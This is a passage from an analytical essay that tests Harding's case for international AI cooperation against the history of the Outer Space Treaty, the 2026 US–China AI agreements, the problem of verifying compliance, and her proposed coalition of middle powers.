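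The treaty supports the people who wanted to act early, but they were able to build on a decade of preparation. Harding could reply that there has been some preparation for governing AI too, including the OECD principles she worked on.

It is less clear whether an incomplete treaty can be completed later. Between 1968 and 1975 governments added agreements on rescue, liability for damage and the registration of spacecraft. The Moon Treaty of 1979 did not win the support of the main space powers, which wanted to keep their right to exploit resources. Sandler (2025) writes in *Governing Outer Space* that new agreements and amendments are now politically unrealistic, and proposes a conference of the Outer Space Treaty's members. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation made a related objection to Harding's argument in Quartz. He said that any first set of rules would be partly wrong or soon out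 of date, so governments should also create a body that can change them. Harding's case for starting small would be stronger if it included such a body.

### Is AI enough like space?

Chesterman calls Harding's cases "curious examples" for an argument about public participation. He writes that private interests now drive space exploration and that Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. Harding had partly anticipated this in her 2020 essay, where she named SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, among the things the treaty didn't account for and warned against simply superimposing past lessons on the present.

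She could also point to the rule that governments must supervise their companies in space. It would be a sensible basis for an agreement on AI, but it would be harder to apply. In the 1960s governments paid for most of what happened in space, whereas by 2022, according to figures that Chesterman cites, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford tracked. Even in space, Barentine and Venkatesan think the US government is yielding to the firms it should be supervising.

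Spaceflight and AI also differ in cost. Very few countries could put anything into orbit in 1967, so an agreement between the two leading space powers covered most of what mattered. Anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it, and no agreement between Washington and Beijing could undo that. Harding could reply that training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies have. That would make the analogy reasonable for the most capable models at the time of their release, but not for AI in general.

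AI is also already in use. Two years before ChatGPT, Khan told Quartz that algorithms were everywhere. In 1967 neither superpower had a moon base to dismantle, but governments and companies already rely on AI systems that they would have to give up or change. Scott adds in *Beyond the Space Race* that the space race mostly affected aerospace and telecommunications, whereas people expect AI to affect every part of the economy. Harding's book describes AI as "a blank sheet for global norms", which Chesterman considers an exaggeration. Harding could answer that some uses of AI are still new enough for governments to rule out before they depend on them.

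The role of nuclear weapons is more awkward for Harding, who rejects the nuclear analogy. The treaty's most important military rule limits nuclear weapons, so her alternative to nuclear arms control is partly an example of it. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* describes the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, as the catalyst for possible cooperation in space. Chesterman notes that AI has so far produced no comparably visceral evidence of the harm it could do. He also suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example for Harding of controlling a technology.

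The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan criticize the treaty's present record, arguing that the institutions created to govern space during the Cold War no longer work well. The treaty has 118 member states, but its enforcement is weak, it has no sure way to settle disputes, and it depends on goodwill that is running out. They think major powers may even have nuclear weapons in orbit already, though they admit this is speculative. Yet they write that the treaty "remains our best option to date". Harding could accept almost all of this, since she predicted in 2020 that the treaty wouldn't last as a framework for the future. She claims that it was worth having anyway, and that even a few decades of restraint on AI would be a considerable achievement.

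### The space race as a reason to win

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the same history to argue for beating China. ZNetwork reports that he compared AI competition to the space race but thought the result would matter far more, because it would decide "who the superpowers of the 21st century are going to be".

The record partly supports him. Kennedy did want to win, and he told Webb to put the moon landing ahead of everything else. The US spent enormous sums and got there first, and nothing in the treaty slowed it down.

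Harding's usual answer, that rivals can cooperate while they compete, applies well to Kennedy, who was trying to beat the Soviet Union to the moon while asking it to share the trip. She could add that the contest didn't decide who the superpowers were, since the Soviet Union lost and remained one for another two decades. Sacks could answer that AI, unlike the moon landing, will bring economic and military power. If he is right, the space race is a poor guide for both him and Harding.

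## What cooperation does she propose, and could it work between rivals?

Harding admires the Outer Space Treaty but doesn't propose an equivalent for AI. She told the University of Cambridge in 2023 that a UN treaty was unlikely, and she has mostly suggested smaller steps: joint research, better use of existing institutions, limits on autonomous weapons, and a coalition of middle powers. The coalition is her most ambitious idea, but it wouldn't include the US or China.

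### Small projects and existing institutions

Harding's most modest proposal is that governments find anything at all to work on together. She compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without exercise, and in her interview with Khalili she asked what countries could share, "even a small thing", without agreeing on everything. Her example in 2023 was the use of AI in climate science, and in 2026 she named security, food security and disease.

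Most of these subjects suit rivals because nobody has to give anything up. If Chinese and American scientists built a model to predict crop failures, both governments could see whether it worked without having to trust each other about their armies. Cooperating on security is harder. Harding didn't tell Khalili what countries would do together in that area, and a joint search for software flaws would show each side what the other's models can do.

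The muscle comparison holds only if small projects lead to larger ones. Harding credits the diplomacy behind the Outer Space Treaty with making the International Space Station possible. American and Russian crews have kept sharing the station since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a joint project can survive a terrible political relationship without improving it.

Her second proposal is to use existing bodies better. "We don't need lots of new institutions," she said in 2023, and she gave the OECD's AI principles as an example of work that governments could build on. China doesn't belong to the OECD, but it belongs to the G20, which in 2019 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. Both rivals have therefore accepted common language through an existing institution. The principles aren't binding, which probably made them easy to accept.

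Her colleague Turobov argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026) that Western policymakers overlook this kind of cooperation. He finds that quite different international forums are already using AI on the same problems without demanding the same regulations. Giving up on uniform rules is sensible when the US and China are involved, but agreeing on how to use AI for farming or health doesn't settle what to do about a dangerous model.

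In 2023, Harding suggested that countries jointly reject lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. This would require much more of them, because their armies would have to give up weapons they may want. She didn't say which weapons a ban should cover or how anyone would enforce it.

### Leading by example

In *AI Needs You*, Harding draws another lesson from ICANN, the internet's domain-name body. It gives companies, engineers and campaign groups a say alongside governments, and the US government had a supervisory role for its first 18 years, until 2016. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed mass internet surveillance by American and British agencies. Harding argues that the surveillance lost both countries trust and nearly broke the ICANN model. She concludes that democracies should follow the rules they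 want others to accept.

Harding's proposal is partly a strategy for winning influence. She said in 2023 that her project was looking for diplomatic openings to "encode a rights-based approach" to AI. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept a Western account of human rights, whatever example democracies set. Undecided countries, such as Brazil or Indonesia, might be more receptive. Winning them over would give democracies more influence relative to China, but it would do little to bring the United States and China closer.

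Countries also have a strong reason to stay in ICANN's common system, because they all want a web address to lead to the same place wherever someone types it. An AI agreement would lack that advantage, since a country can build and use a powerful AI model without any agreement with others.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments made some agreements on AI in autumn 2026. In September they held a first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. According to China's official account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries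 could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The visit produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

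CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. Analysts still thought it was useful because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. This is close to what Harding means by keeping the muscle in use.

On 10 November, ahead of a further Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

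Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also covered trade and chips, but not whether the new dialogue had held the round due that month. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by the end of November how the military understanding would work.

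Competition went on as before. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

These events support Harding's long-standing view that rivals can compete and cooperate at once, but they are harder to fit with her warning that arms-race talk rules out cooperation. Berkowitz reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race, yet Trump still made the agreements. Harding could answer that the framing kept the agreements small. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add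 new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On this evidence, the framing limits how far a government will cooperate with a rival but doesn't stop the two from talking.

The specific measures so far concern incidents, testing and weapons, not climate, food or disease. Fear of an accident seems to have motivated the two governments more than the prospect of shared benefits, although Harding emphasizes the benefits more.

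### How would either side check?

A government that restrains itself while its rival secretly carries on may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. It will therefore want to check that its rival is complying, and the difficulty of checking is the biggest obstacle to any serious agreement on AI. During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit and track the satellites it launched.

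AI development is much harder to observe. A satellite can find a large data centre and help analysts estimate how much electricity it uses, but the building looks the same whether the computers inside are training a weapons system or recommending videos. Inspectors could count advanced chips, which are scarce and come from few factories, but they would miss computing power that developers rent abroad. The American restrictions of November covered overseas data centres for that reason. Anyone with access to a finished model can also copy it.

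The Shenzhen understanding would be especially difficult to verify. Whether a person approves an attack depends on software settings and orders, which an army could change quickly without outsiders noticing. A person might also be involved in name only, like an officer with a few seconds to approve a long list of targets. Bessent also described the understanding loosely, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A missile-defence system that fires automatically might break the first rule but not the second.

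The incident channel is easier because neither side gives up a capability by joining it. But a government may not want to report an accident that reveals what it was building. The channel is most likely to work when a problem endangers both countries and the one that caused it would be hurt by staying silent, for instance if a model were attacking computer networks in both.

Sharing test methods may matter more than it sounds, because if the two countries ever wanted to limit what models can do, they would first need to agree on how to measure it.

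Harding didn't explain to either the University of Cambridge or Khalili how rivals would verify each other's compliance. Her emphasis on small projects partly answers this, because joint work on crops or disease needs little checking. Those projects wouldn't slow an arms race, though a ban on autonomous weapons might. She doesn't say how such a ban would be verified.

### The middle-power coalition

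Harding's coalition avoids the verification problem because it doesn't ask the rivals to restrain themselves. She suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK as possible members. She told Khalili that India would bring enormous scale and a population that already uses technology widely, Britain would bring talent and an advanced start-up sector, and Canada would bring critical minerals.

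Liu (2026), who also works on AIxGEO, notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that Japan produces chemicals that chipmakers need. South Korea and Germany together purified about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, although China is the largest source of the raw material. The French company Soitec makes substrates, the base layers on which manufacturers build light-based components for advanced AI chips.

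Pooling these strengths should give the members leverage because no country can build everything itself, which Harding says is true even of the US and China. If a superpower threatened to withhold chips from one member, the others could threaten to withhold minerals or scientists, or to stop buying its products. A country acting alone has less to bargain with. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an AI policy adviser says "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development.

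Harding thinks the coalition is compatible with sovereign AI, which she calls "really, really important" for Britain and Europe. Britain could specialise in some areas and depend on trusted partners for others. Liu gives the example of the British government's Sovereign AI unit, which invests in companies like a venture capital firm. It has put money into Isomorphic Labs to strengthen Britain's position in drug design. Isomorphic was a good choice for that purpose, but Google's parent company founded it, so a sovereign AI programme can still end up backing an American offshoot.

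Harding describes countries denying one another chips and minerals as part of the present mess, but her coalition would need to be able to do the same to have power. If it actually cut off supplies, it might soon have less to threaten with, because the target could develop its own. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Liu reports that South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own.

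The 2019 dispute is also a warning about the membership, since Japan and South Korea are both on Harding's list.

### Do the six have enough in common?

Many governments share the wish behind Harding's proposal. At Davos in January 2026, Carney said middle powers shouldn't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud-computing companies). Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) surveyed government AI strategies on three continents and found governments determined not to let Washington and Beijing alone dictate the future.

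They have behaved differently under pressure. Crawford and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Mythos in April, Canada, Japan and the European Union were among those that sought access to it to protect themselves from attacks. At the G7 summit in June, within days of the US order that took Anthropic's models off the market, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition on AI risks. According to BetaKit, Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead one.

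Most of Harding's six countries have also joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished models, though France takes part through the EU. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* lists Japan, South Korea and the EU among the 24 signatories. Britain and India have signed too. The EU joined in late June after initial opposition from France. Brookings concludes that middle powers align with Washington by default when they haven't built a framework of their own. Harding could use this to argue for building one, but the countries may also have joined because the US has more to offer them than they can offer one another.

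Their wider interests differ too. Japan and South Korea rely on the US for their defence, so it's hard to believe either would cut off an American company on India's behalf. India has avoided formal alliances since independence. France makes trade policy jointly with the rest of the EU, so it can't bargain freely as one of six.

Money is another difficulty, because governments that pooled their budgets to train frontier models would have to agree on where to put the data centres and which companies to pay. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* accepts that countries like Britain and Canada won't win the race to build ever larger models, but argues that they could win at putting AI to use by collaborating. In manufacturing, healthcare or shipping, it argues, wide deployment often matters at least as much as having a slightly better model. This is a sensible aim for most of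 the economy, but it wouldn't have helped much in April, when governments wanted Mythos because it was better than the alternatives.

Liu's proposal is narrower than Harding's coalition. Small groups of countries would form around particular products that each member helps to make. Their regulations wouldn't need to be identical, but they would need to provide equivalent security and accountability. In Liu's main example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies handle different stages of making light-based components for AI chips. Because each depends on the others, none can easily coerce the rest.

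This looks more workable, since the partners already have a practical reason to deal with one another. It also suggests that Harding may have chosen her six members on the wrong basis. Liu's example includes only one of them, along with a company from the United States, which isn't on her list. The Netherlands isn't on it either, although Liu points out that machines from the Dutch company ASML could be used to cut any country off from advanced chips.

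Liu's case is still a research plan. The companies in the example came together through ordinary trade, and AIxGEO has not yet tested whether governments could use such links as protection against a superpower. Harding's version is less developed. She told Khalili who might join and why they would be stronger together, but not what they would sign, who would lead them, or what would happen if Washington offered one of them a better deal.
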